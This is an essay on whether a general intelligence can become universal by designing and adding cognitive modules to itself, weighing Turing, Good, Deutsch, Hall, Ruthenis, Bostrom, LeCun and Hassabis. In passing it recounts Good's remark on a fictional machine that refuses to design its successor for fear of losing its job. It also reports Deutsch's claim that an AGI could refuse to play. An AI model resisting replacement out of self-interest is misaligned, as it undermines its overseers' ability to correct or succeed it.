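# Can a General Intelligence Become Universal by Building Its Own Cognitive Modules?

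## The argument and the terms it depends on

A computer system can be good at reasoning and engineering and still be unable to write a poem. It might stay that way, or it might study poems, work out what writing one takes, design a component that can do it, and add that component to itself. If it can do this for poetry, it may also be able to do it for music, chess, diplomacy and whatever else it lacks. The gaps it starts with would then matter much less than they seem to, because there would be no ability it could never acquire, and the system would in some sense be universal.

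Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any mind is universal. Some, including the physicist David Deutsch, hold that minds become universal when they cross a threshold and that humans have crossed it. Others think every intelligence remains a specialist, however capable it gets. Still others expect abilities to widen gradually, with no point at which the limits disappear. Much of the dispute depends on the module-building argument. A module is a specialised component of a mind or program that handles one kind of task.

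### The argument in steps

Pieces of the argument turn up in many places. The version below is a reconstruction.

1. Every cognitive ability rests on some mechanism, and that mechanism could be built.
2. Designing mechanisms is itself a cognitive task, and general intelligence covers it.
3. A generally intelligent system can discover which abilities it lacks, and can obtain what it needs to build them.
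4. What the system builds and adds to itself counts as its own ability.

Therefore no ability stays out of the system's reach.

The first step is the least controversial. People write poems and have physical brains, so some physical mechanism is enough for writing poems. Someone who thinks poetry requires an immaterial soul will object, but others can accept this step without conceding much, since "could be built" leaves open who could build the mechanism and what resources they would need.

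Most of the argument's problems are in step 2. Designing mechanisms involves many different tasks, and a system might be excellent at designing bridges but hopeless at designing anything that writes. "General intelligence covers design" can mean that it covers many design problems or all of them, and the conclusion follows only if it covers all of them. That is a strong requirement, because the system must be able to design mechanisms for abilities it does not have and may not understand.

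Step 3 has a related weakness. A system that cannot write poetry may also be unable to tell a good poem from a bad one. It would then have no evaluation signal, meaning anything a builder can use to determine whether a new module works, such as a test, a proof check or a reader's judgement. Step 4 makes a difference in real cases. Someone who takes lessons and improves has learned to write poetry, while someone who commissions a poem has not. A system that trains a separate poetry program and calls on it when needed falls somewhere between these two cases.

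### Turing and Good

Poetry has been an example of a missing ability since the beginning of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human by typing questions. In a sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and the witness answers, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." The witness then takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. Turing later remarks that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, so the refusal may also be deliberate. Whether or not it is, a witness who can't write poetry can still pass for an intelligent human, since many people can't write sonnets.

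Turing did not think the gap had to be permanent. Later in the paper, he imagines a machine that does write sonnets and can explain, when questioned, why "a winter's day" would not do in place of "a summer's day". He also expected that machines would soon help to write their own programs, and would modify those programs after observing the results of their own behaviour, which is one way a machine might gain new abilities.

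The more developed proposal is the "child machine". Turing guessed that a program able to play the game well would need at most about a billion digits, and reckoned that sixty programmers working at his pace of a thousand digits a day would take fifty years to write it. He thought it would be quicker to write a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then teach it. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change its structure and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection.

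A child machine acquires abilities that its programmer never wrote down, but other people teach it and decide whether a change has made it better. The module-building argument needs more than this, because the system has to teach itself and judge whether its own changes are improvements.

The second step comes almost word for word from the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Machine design is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good (1962) had earlier imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. The 1965 paper also comes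 close to module-building in a passing comment on a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". The paper mentions poetry only as one of the jobs that an ultraintelligent machine might do at high speed.

Good's machine, however, already beats humans at everything, so it has no gaps to fill. According to the module-building argument, a system that can design but lacks many other abilities will gain the rest through its design ability alone. The physicist Max Tegmark made roughly that claim in *Life 3.0* (2017). In a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's review *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Tegmark sets the threshold for "universal intelligence" at the intelligence needed for AI design, because a machine past that point could, with enough time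 and resources, make itself as good at any goal as any other intelligent entity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a narrower, related idea. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, an AI with strong AI-research skills might build its own social skills.

The economist Hanson was unpersuaded by Tegmark. He thinks the claim assumes a simple architecture that first improves at abstract thinking and then learns any particular skill from modest amounts of data, and that nothing in the record of related systems makes such an architecture likely. This objection applies to steps 2 and 3 together, since the ability to design something may not be separable from knowledge of it.

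### General intelligence

How much step 2 assumes depends on what "general intelligence" means. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took informal definitions of human intelligence from experts, extracted their common features and turned them into a measure for arbitrary machines. In words, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

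Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The weighting heavily favours simple environments. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, it counts about a thousandth as much.

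The word "universal" in the title means that the measure applies to any agent, not that a high-scoring agent can do everything. An agent could fail completely in a great many environments and still score well, provided those environments were complicated and so had little weight. The score also depends on the reference machine chosen for measuring program length, and Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) points out in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that a suitable choice can make any agent optimal by this measure. The formula is therefore better treated as a precise statement of an idea than as a way to rank real systems.

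In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet shifted the emphasis from what a system can do to how efficiently it learns new skills. Efficiency is the more useful measure here because it bears on how much a system would need in order to build a module. Two systems might both learn to write passable verse, one after reading a hundred poems and the other after a hundred million, but only the first could also learn a kind of writing that survives in a few dozen examples.

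Some definitions of general intelligence settle the question in advance. Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines it as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given sufficient time and information. A module-building argument that starts from this definition assumes its conclusion. Definitions that use the phrase "a wide range" avoid this, because the argument must then show that a wide range can become an unlimited one. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use a definition of this sort and conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along very many dimensions, with no non-arbitrary way to weight them into a single scale or threshold.

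In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a further distinction that fits the poetry case well. He separated fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems that prior knowledge does not solve, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired. Crystallised intelligence includes vocabulary and knowing how a sonnet goes. The two correlate in humans, but fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge often keep growing for decades. Cattell later suggested that people develop crystallised skills by using their fluid ability to learn.

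The system that cannot write a poem has plenty of fluid intelligence but a gap in its crystallised intelligence, and the module-building argument amounts to the claim that enough fluid intelligence can fill any such gap. But some gaps do not look like missing knowledge. A colour-blind person may reason well and have had every lesson about colour, yet still be unable to tell some colours apart. To close a gap like that, a system would have to change its own machinery, which goes well beyond what Cattell meant by investment.

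### Two senses of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its best-known technical meaning in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor's modules are inborn, fast and specialised. Each has its own place in the brain and is "encapsulated", meaning that it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. Visual illusions are the usual example. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

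Later writers used the term "module" more loosely. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Mia-Katrin Kvalsund and Mikkel Elle Lepperød, 2025) traces how Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended modules to the whole brain while moving away from the requirements of location and encapsulation. It also traces how Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* described the mind as many expert agents communicating with each other. Some researchers then denied that the brain has specialised modules at all, citing evidence that it reuses the same regions for different functions. In AI the word has no settled definition, though most authors use it for a specialised part of a network with few connections to the rest.

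Fodor's definition of a module includes being inborn, so no mind can build itself a module in his sense. The argument depends on a looser, functional sense, in which a module is any component that handles one kind of task, whether the mind was born with it, learned it or built it. Tegmark used the term this way in a Science Friday interview, where he described going to law school or studying Spanish as installing software modules. Such a module need not occupy a separate brain region or file.

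The looser sense lets the argument get started, but a module built to replace a missing one may do the job quite differently. *Self-improving AI* (John Storrs Hall, 2007) gives the example of four-dimensional objects. People cannot visualise them, but can find other ways to represent them, manipulate them mentally and predict their properties, and this gets easier with practice. A mathematician who has learned to do this gives the right answers without seeing the object. Whether the gap has closed depends on whether the missing ability was answering questions about the object or seeing it. Writing poetry seems more like answering, since readers receive the poem, though some would dispute that how a poem came about is irrelevant to what it is.

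### Three strengths of "universal"

People who call a mind universal may mean that it could do anything given unlimited time and memory. Turing described a "human computer", a clerk who follows a book of rules exactly, has an unlimited supply of paper, and receives altered rules for each new job. Such a clerk can carry out any program. Digital computers share this property, called computational universality. If speed is ignored, one suitably programmed machine can do the work of all the others. But somebody still has to supply the clerk's book. The module-building argument is about finding the right program, which the ability to run every program does not guarantee.

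A more demanding claim, effective universality, is that a mind could acquire any ability that some feasible system could have, using obtainable amounts of time, data and computing power. This claim matters to someone who wants to know whether a system will ever write poems. Hall asks something close to this, namely whether learning machines have a level of capability, analogous to universality in computation, at which a program can improve itself without limit. Hall warns that if humans make a machine as intelligent as themselves, it does not follow that either the humans or the machine can keep improving indefinitely. According to Derek Sivers's notes on *Life 3.0*, Tegmark instead defines universal intelligence as the ability to acquire general intelligence given access to data and resources, so a universal system may at first be able to do little.

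Another claim is that a mind can already do everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that no finite entity could achieve all possible goals in all possible environments, but the module-building argument does not depend on there being one that could. Some objections apply only to the claim that a mind can already do everything. For example, a person's inability to play the violin today counts against that claim, but it is no evidence about what the person could learn.

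Chess shows how a mind can be universal given unlimited time but not in the time it has. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person with the program on paper could follow the same instructions and arrive at the same moves. But to examine the some 36 billion positions the machine could get through in three minutes, a person working without sleep at one position a minute would need about 68,000 years. Studying chess in the ordinary way does not close the gap either. The essay *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the superiority of chess programs as a reason to call human intelligence general but not universal.

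A defender of the module-building argument can reply that humans did acquire superhuman chess ability by building Deep Blue, which took years rather than millennia. The essay excludes this example by asking what people can do with their brains alone, but step 4 would allow it if the machine counted as part of its builders. The skull is at least a plausible boundary for a human. The reply is much stronger for a program that writes a chess engine and runs it in its own memory, because no such physical boundary separates the program from the engine.

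## The case that a mind becomes universal once it can build what it lacks

A program that writes and runs a chess engine has gained one ability, but it may not be able to gain another. Some people think there is a threshold past which a mind can always gain another, so that none of its gaps is permanent. David Deutsch, John Storrs Hall, Thane Ruthenis and Nick Bostrom have given reasons for views of this kind. Deutsch says that every person has crossed the threshold, Hall is sure only that the scientific community has, and Ruthenis looks for it in a particular mechanism inside the mind. Bostrom makes a narrower claim about what minds can build.

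### Jumps to universality

Deutsch starts from a pattern in inventions, many of them much older than computers. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls it the "jump to universality". People gradually improve a system for some limited purpose, and then one more improvement lets it do everything in its domain.

Writing is one example. In a script with a separate picture for each word, anyone who coins a word must also invent a sign for it. A phonetic alphabet can encode every possible word made up of the sounds it covers, including words nobody has spoken yet, according to Fourmilab's review of Deutsch's book. Number systems made a similar jump. The largest basic Roman numeral is M, for a thousand, so writing a million takes either a thousand Ms or a new symbol. With ten digits and place value, people can write any whole number without adding symbols.

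In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch uses washing machines as an example from computing. Half a century ago, they had custom circuits that could only run washing machines. Manufacturers then found it cheaper to install a general-purpose chip and program it, so a washing machine now contains a universal computer, although nobody wanted one for doing laundry. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that the chip would be a bad choice for playing video games. Deutsch agreed that hardware for input and output will stay specialised, and said that only the underlying computation becomes general.

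Each of these systems is universal only within some domain. Place-value notation for whole numbers can't express one third until someone extends it, and an alphabet can't record a sound it has no letter for. These examples show that jumps to universality happen, but not that there is one for minds or what its domain would be. Deutsch thinks there is one and that its domain is explanation.

### People as universal explainers

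Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says they do this by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) says that Bayesian updating, which adjusts confidence in hypotheses as evidence comes in, can't replace this process because it only chooses among guesses that someone has already made.

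In Naval's interview *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Deutsch says that being universal means being able to reach any idea and criticise it, and he contrasts this with biological evolution. Evolution can only reach a new design through small changes, and the organism has to survive each one. An aircraft designer can propose in one sentence to replace the whole tailplane, even if every design between the old one and the new one would crash. An engineer can also think of paper wings and reject them without building anything.

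This matters for module-building because a half-finished module often does nothing useful, so a builder that could only move from one working version to the next would never reach some designs. Criticism also gives the builder its own way to judge ideas, at least where it understands the subject well enough to see what's wrong with them.

It is less clear why explanation should have no limits. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if humans lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If humans lack something that no automation could supply, Deutsch thinks Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch equates with believing in the supernatural.

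The second half of this answer skips a step. A phenomenon could obey natural laws and have an explanation that some other kind of mind understands but humans never find, and nothing about that would be supernatural. To rule this out, Deutsch needs to show that humans can understand anything another mind can understand.

He tries to do so in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, where he divides the question into hardware and software. On hardware, he says that a brain can run any program that another computer can, apart from limits on speed and memory, and that people can overcome those limits with the same technology the faster machine uses. On software, he considers the possibility that love or mathematical insight depends on a special part of the brain that some minds lack. Any such part, he says, is a computer that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with neighbouring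 parts. An artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so a person born unable to love could have one fitted and then feel love.

This is very nearly the module-building argument, with an implant as the module. It supports step 1, the claim that the mechanism behind any ability could be built. It supports step 2 less, because Deutsch doesn't say who designs the implant. Engineers could copy the relevant part from people who have it, but if nobody had it, they would not know which signals the device should produce. Deutsch also answers the software question with another argument about hardware. That argument shows that a brain could be given the means to have any concept, but leaves open whether people could reach every concept by thinking.

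### From computing to explaining

Running a program seems to be different from understanding something. Turing's clerk could work through every step of an alien physicist's reasoning by hand and finish with no idea what the alien had understood. Perhaps the whole system of clerk, rules and paper understands the physics, but the clerk doesn't. So being able to run the alien's program doesn't show that a human could understand the alien's theory.

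Deutsch's defenders reply that he never equated computational universality with the ability to come up with new explanations. The Deep Dish's *Book Review* describes computational universality as necessary but not sufficient, since a hacked Game Boy could run any program but doesn't write poetry. Humans can also come up with new explanations. In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch similarly told Pinker that a universal machine comes with almost none of the knowledge it would need, and that creating that knowledge is "the real problem".

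I think the defenders are right about what Deutsch believes. But if explaining is a separate ability, the claim that it is universal needs support that theorems about computers can't provide. Deutsch does seem to rely on those theorems in the 2019 essay, where he notes that universal computers can emulate one another and writes, "Hence human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory. (By an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a program that can create explanations.) Emulation shows that a suitably extended brain could host an AGI's thoughts, but not that a person could arrive at those thoughts from the ideas he or she has now.

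The remaining claim is a conjecture, supported mainly by the success of science. Nobody can point to something whose explanation humans are unable to understand, but this is weak evidence for Deutsch's view because people would have trouble recognising such a thing. He would probably accept the word "conjecture", since he told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, and that even mathematicians arrive at their knowledge by guessing.

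Patel asked Deutsch about people who don't look like universal explainers. In a national literacy survey, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level, where people can't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that a problem this common can't be a hardware defect, and that these people could even learn quantum computing if they wanted to and learned the culture that surrounds it. He compared them to a man he knows of who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. He may be right, but this reply makes the theory hard to test, because he can attribute almost any failure to learn, except one caused by brain damage, to motivation or culture.

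### Why Deutsch expects a single jump

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch guesses that AI will arrive in a jump to universality from something much less powerful. He says that chatbots can get gradually better at imitating humans, but he doesn't count this as progress towards thinking. He also observes that creativity, consciousness and the other distinctive features of human minds seem to have appeared together. Since he knows of no good argument that they can be achieved separately, he tentatively assumes that they can't.

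He gave another reason in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). Humans can create explanations and apes can't, he argues, so the information needed for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that programmers need only one more idea to build an AGI. But those few differences might only complete a large mechanism that apes already mostly have, and a programmer starting from nothing would have to build that mechanism too. He also wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years, a judgement that predates large language models.

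A better argument comes from the dialogue Walker hosted. Suppose engineers in 1900 had built a machine to find new ways of generating electricity, and limited it to the kinds of knowledge that seemed relevant at the time. It would never have considered the uranium atom, so it would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks any fixed boundary on a machine's ideas will eventually cause this kind of failure. This is a good reason to want a mind without boundaries, but it doesn't show that such a mind is possible, or that minds with wide but finite boundaries can't exist.

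Deutsch also ties universality to personhood. In the Oxford Martin School essay he defines people by their ability to create new explanations, so an AGI would be a person whatever its hardware. He says it would also choose its own goals, so it could learn to win at chess but could also choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or refuse to play. By the same reasoning, a universal system that had never written a poem might have no interest in learning how. Pinker disagrees, and thinks a machine could invent melodies on request without wanting any freedom. The module-building argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns what a system could acquire, whatever the system wants.

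The history of early humans is a problem for a theory of sudden jumps. In Sana Labs' interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must already have had explanatory knowledge, because their technology would have been impossible without it. Yet almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. His explanation is that early people used their creativity to imitate their elders accurately, while their cultures suppressed anything new. If so, a mind can become universal and show little sign of it for a very long time.

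Deutsch thinks no ordinary software test could detect when a mind becomes universal. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch did accept this as convincing evidence of general intelligence, though most humans wouldn't meet that standard.

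### Hall's two questions

Deutsch holds that humans are universal. Hall treats this as separate from whether a universal level of learning exists, since humans may be below that level even if it exists.

Hall also tries to separate speed from universality. In 2007, he estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Such a machine would be very impressive, but it might just reach the same limits as a person sooner.

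Sceptics used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit. They pointed out that self-improving programs had always stalled, and Hall agreed that the evidence up to then favoured the sceptics. But he thought two analogies from biology supported the opposite view.

The first is self-reproduction. Living cells can copy themselves, though no existing manufacturing system can. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a design for a machine that could. It has a constructor, which can build any machine from a description, and a copier, which duplicates descriptions. To reproduce, the machine needs a description of itself. The constructor follows this description to build a second machine, and the copier duplicates it to put inside the new machine. Because the copier duplicates the description, the description doesn't have to contain a description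 of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. If someone adds the plan for an extra device to the description, the offspring will have a part that its parent lacked.

Hall imagines that a mind might have a "concept constructor" that works similarly. A software mind could then extend itself by writing more software. He compares it to a growing animal, which eats in nibbles when small and in gulps when large. Given enough time, the small animal could have eaten all the same food.

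The analogy helps show how a mind could build something more complex than itself. But von Neumann's machine builds only what is in its description, so someone or something must first come up with that description. A system that has no idea how to write poetry doesn't have a description of a module that could write it.

Hall's second analogy is with evolution, which does produce plans. Each new structure that evolves increases the number of possible next steps, so the search should keep getting harder. Hall says that, by the sceptics' reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, it must have some way of narrowing the search as organisms become more complex. Part of the answer may be that genes represent bodies so that small genetic changes often produce interesting changes in the whole animal. If researchers understood how this works, they might be able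 to use it in software.

I find this the more useful of the two analogies, because evolution is a real search that kept going. But it had billions of years and enormous populations, and even a search that never stops can miss things, just as someone can count even numbers forever without reaching seven. Deutsch tells Naval that evolution will never produce a defence against asteroids, because they hit only once every few million years, too rarely to affect natural selection. By Deutsch's standard, then, evolution clearly isn't universal, though Hall suggests it may be a second example of universality.

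Hall concludes that universality is possible, basing this mostly on the collective progress of science. He also mentions Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can fully carry out. He allows that the average person may be just below the universal level. He therefore expects that AI systems would have to become as capable as research scientists, and form a community, before they could keep improving themselves without limit.

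### A model-builder and a planner

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, described a more specific mechanism in 2023. In his account, a mind must be able to construct arbitrary models, meaning mathematical objects that could describe any environment, including abstract ones. It must also have a planner that can use any of these models to decide what to do.

A system could meet the first requirement without the second. For example, a machine might work out the rules of an unfamiliar game perfectly but be unable to use them, because it acts only on fixed habits and none of them apply to the game. Ruthenis thinks animals mostly avoid this problem by learning a concept and a response to it together. An animal tries a new fruit, likes or dislikes the taste, and remembers the fruit as good or bad. But a person who has just heard the rules of a game can work out some good moves before playing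 it.

In this picture, habits are modules, and the planner produces new ones. Ruthenis argues that a stock of habits can't improve itself, however large, while a system that can derive new habits can become more capable through its own thinking. In Cattell's terms, the stock is crystallised intelligence, and the ability to derive new habits is fluid intelligence.

Ruthenis believes that a mind either has this machinery or doesn't, and compares it to computational universality, where the requirements are modest but a system that falls just short is much more limited than one that meets them. Ruthenis also draws a comparison with probability theory, where a few reasonable demands on how to handle uncertainty are enough to determine the rules. Perhaps general intelligence can also be done in only one way.

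A mind is smaller than the world, so it has to work with summaries. People treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market, and these summaries follow different rules from the things they summarise. Ruthenis argues that because a mind can't know in advance what the next summary will be like, it has to be able to model anything. If so, human understanding has only quantitative limits, such as working memory, and pen and paper help with those.

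I don't think this follows. If the world keeps producing unfamiliar things, minds that can model more of them will do better, but a mind that can model only most of them could still get by. The comparison with computers also has a problem. Computers became universal decades ago, and a programmer could write a planner that tries every possible model and every possible plan. In principle it meets both requirements, but on most interesting problems it would never finish. A useful planner has to find good models and plans quickly, and some planners are quicker than others, so the property that matters may come in degrees after all.

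Ruthenis expects the effects to take time to appear. The mechanism might form suddenly, but at first it could have little computing power, and the rest of the mind might rely on old habits and not be adapted to using it. The system's behaviour would change noticeably only later. Ruthenis's example is that humans went on hunting and gathering for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size. Deutsch also describes a delay in early humans, but he blames their cultures for it. Such a delay could lead observers to mistake a system that has already crossed the threshold for a limited one.

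A threshold could also come from gradual improvement, without any new mechanism. Suppose that each module a mind builds allows it to build r more modules on average. Starting from one module, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 modules when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit. A mind could therefore improve smoothly and still pass from a limited number of modules to an unlimited one. This simple model assumes that r stays the same, but later modules may be harder to build than earlier ones. Even an unlimited number of modules might not include one for poetry, just as the even numbers are unlimited but don't include seven.

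### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares minds by what they could eventually build. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, lists three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, just as humans can do things that other animals can't.

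These forms are good at different tasks, so they differ in direct reach, which is what a mind can do as it is. The summary's notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. Indirect reach also includes what a mind can do by first building something else. Bostrom claims all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. If two minds can each build the other, each can do indirectly whatever the other can do directly.

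This makes the module-building argument easier to defend, because a mind doesn't have to design every module itself. If it can build a better designer, it can leave the poetry module to that designer. By the same reasoning, humans would have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence if they could build one.

Fourmilab's review similarly describes Deutsch's theory as saying that humans can explain everything, either by continuing to guess and criticise or by building the tools they need, which might even include our "intellectually transcendent descendents". But if only the descendants understand an explanation, humans have produced something that understands it, which is much less than understanding it themselves. The difference may matter less for poetry, since a reader can enjoy a poem whoever wrote it.

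Bostrom's claim starts with minds that are already superintelligent, so it leaves open how capable a mind must be to build a superintelligence. It also has no time limit. Suppose a large group of human-level minds would need a thousand years to design a quality superintelligence. Everything the superintelligence could do is within the group's indirect reach, provided the group survives, keeps its resources and doesn't lose interest, but nobody alive at the start would benefit. If the same minds ran a thousand times faster, they could do a thousand years of thinking in one year. Any experiments they needed would still take just as long, which is why Deutsch and Pinker, in Walker's dialogue, both doubt that an AI could improve itself in a sudden runaway. Deutsch and Ruthenis treat speed as a merely quantitative limit, but it matters for effective universality because it can determine whether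 a mind ever gets the ability it lacks.

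## The case that every intelligence stays specialised

Deutsch and Ruthenis treat limits on speed and memory as minor, because pencils and computers can ease them. Yann LeCun thinks these limits help make every mind a specialist. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He dislikes the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks no intelligence is general, not even human intelligence. Steven Pinker and the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel have other reasons to doubt that a mind could become universal. Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have more of, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even very capable AI systems to keep failing at tasks that people find easy.

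### Limits that nobody notices

In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun imagines an operation on an infant's optic nerve. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the scene. This suits the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to others close by. Suppose a surgeon cut the nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres' signals in a fixed way. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the neurons that need to compare neighbouring points would not be connected.

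He then counts the things a visual system could in principle learn to recognise. If each fibre is either on or off, two fibres have 4 possible patterns, and there are 16 ways to sort those patterns into two classes. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns, which can be sorted in 2^(2^1,000,000) ways. A brain can learn only a minute fraction of them. LeCun says people feel general anyway because they can't imagine the tasks they are missing. He compares this to a container of gas. People track its pressure and temperature and treat the motion of the individual molecules as heat, but that motion could have structure that humans can't perceive.

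The counting argument applies to every physical system, so it is less damaging than it looks. Most of those ways of sorting follow no rule, so a machine could store one only by listing the answer for each of the 2^1,000,000 patterns, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Defenders of effective universality already accept that no machine can do everything, and their claim covers only the abilities that some feasible system could have. LeCun would need to find a task that a buildable machine could do and that people could never come to do, even by building things.

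Engineers could probably deal with the shuffled nerve, though it might seem to be such a task. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a computer that recorded which fibres tend to fire together could work out their original order, and a second device could then unshuffle them. The child's visual cortex can't make this repair, but other people can because they understand the problem from outside.

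LeCun's deeper worry is about problems that nobody can understand from outside. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports that he said in a talk at Columbia University that the problems people can imagine are just the problems people can imagine. This is a tautology, but it explains why a narrow mind would feel general from the inside, and why the success of science is only weak evidence for Deutsch's view. It doesn't show that there are problems people can't imagine, or that anyone would care about them.

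People have also found some of their own blind spots. Nobody perceives echoes as a bat does, yet biologists worked out that bats navigate by them, and engineers built sonar. Step 3 of the module-building argument requires a system to discover the abilities it lacks, and this example shows that a mind can sometimes discover one it has never had. It is much harder to know whether a mind can always do so, for the reason LeCun gives.

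### What Hassabis claims for brains

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

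Hassabis makes a practical claim and a theoretical one. The practical claim is that brains are "extremely general". LeCun had said that humans "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that humans invented chess at all, along with science and 747s, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis thinks that, in theory, a general system's architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He applies this to both human brains and AI foundation models (the large models behind chatbots) because he considers them "approximate Turing Machines".

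He accepts that a finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, and he doesn't claim that any actual brain could learn everything. He also accepts that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen doesn't play perfectly because his memory and time are finite. He doesn't say that a brain could find the missing program for itself, and his list of time, memory and data doesn't include a method for finding it.

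The theoretical claim is also too broad to settle the matter. If today's AI models are approximate Turing machines too, then being one isn't enough for the kind of general intelligence Hassabis is trying to build. A month later, he told an audience at Davos that reaching AGI might take "one or two more breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2026).

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their tone suggests. LeCun is describing what finite brains can do, and Hassabis concedes that finite brains specialise. Hassabis's strongest claim is about what a system could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun's examples of slow and forgetful humans don't refute it. Effective universality, which assumes only obtainable resources, lies between the two positions. The 747 is the most relevant evidence in the exchange because it shows that people can reach abilities far from anything they evolved to do, though it can't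 show what the limits of those abilities are.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and add that it would make little difference if they were, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They use Carlsen as an example too. Many consider him the best human player of all time, but an ordinary programmer can now write software that beats him, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards.

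They want researchers to stop aiming for AGI and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't, though the paper doesn't define "useful". They measure SAI by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiency, but they refuse to call SAI general and don't want human performance as the benchmark.

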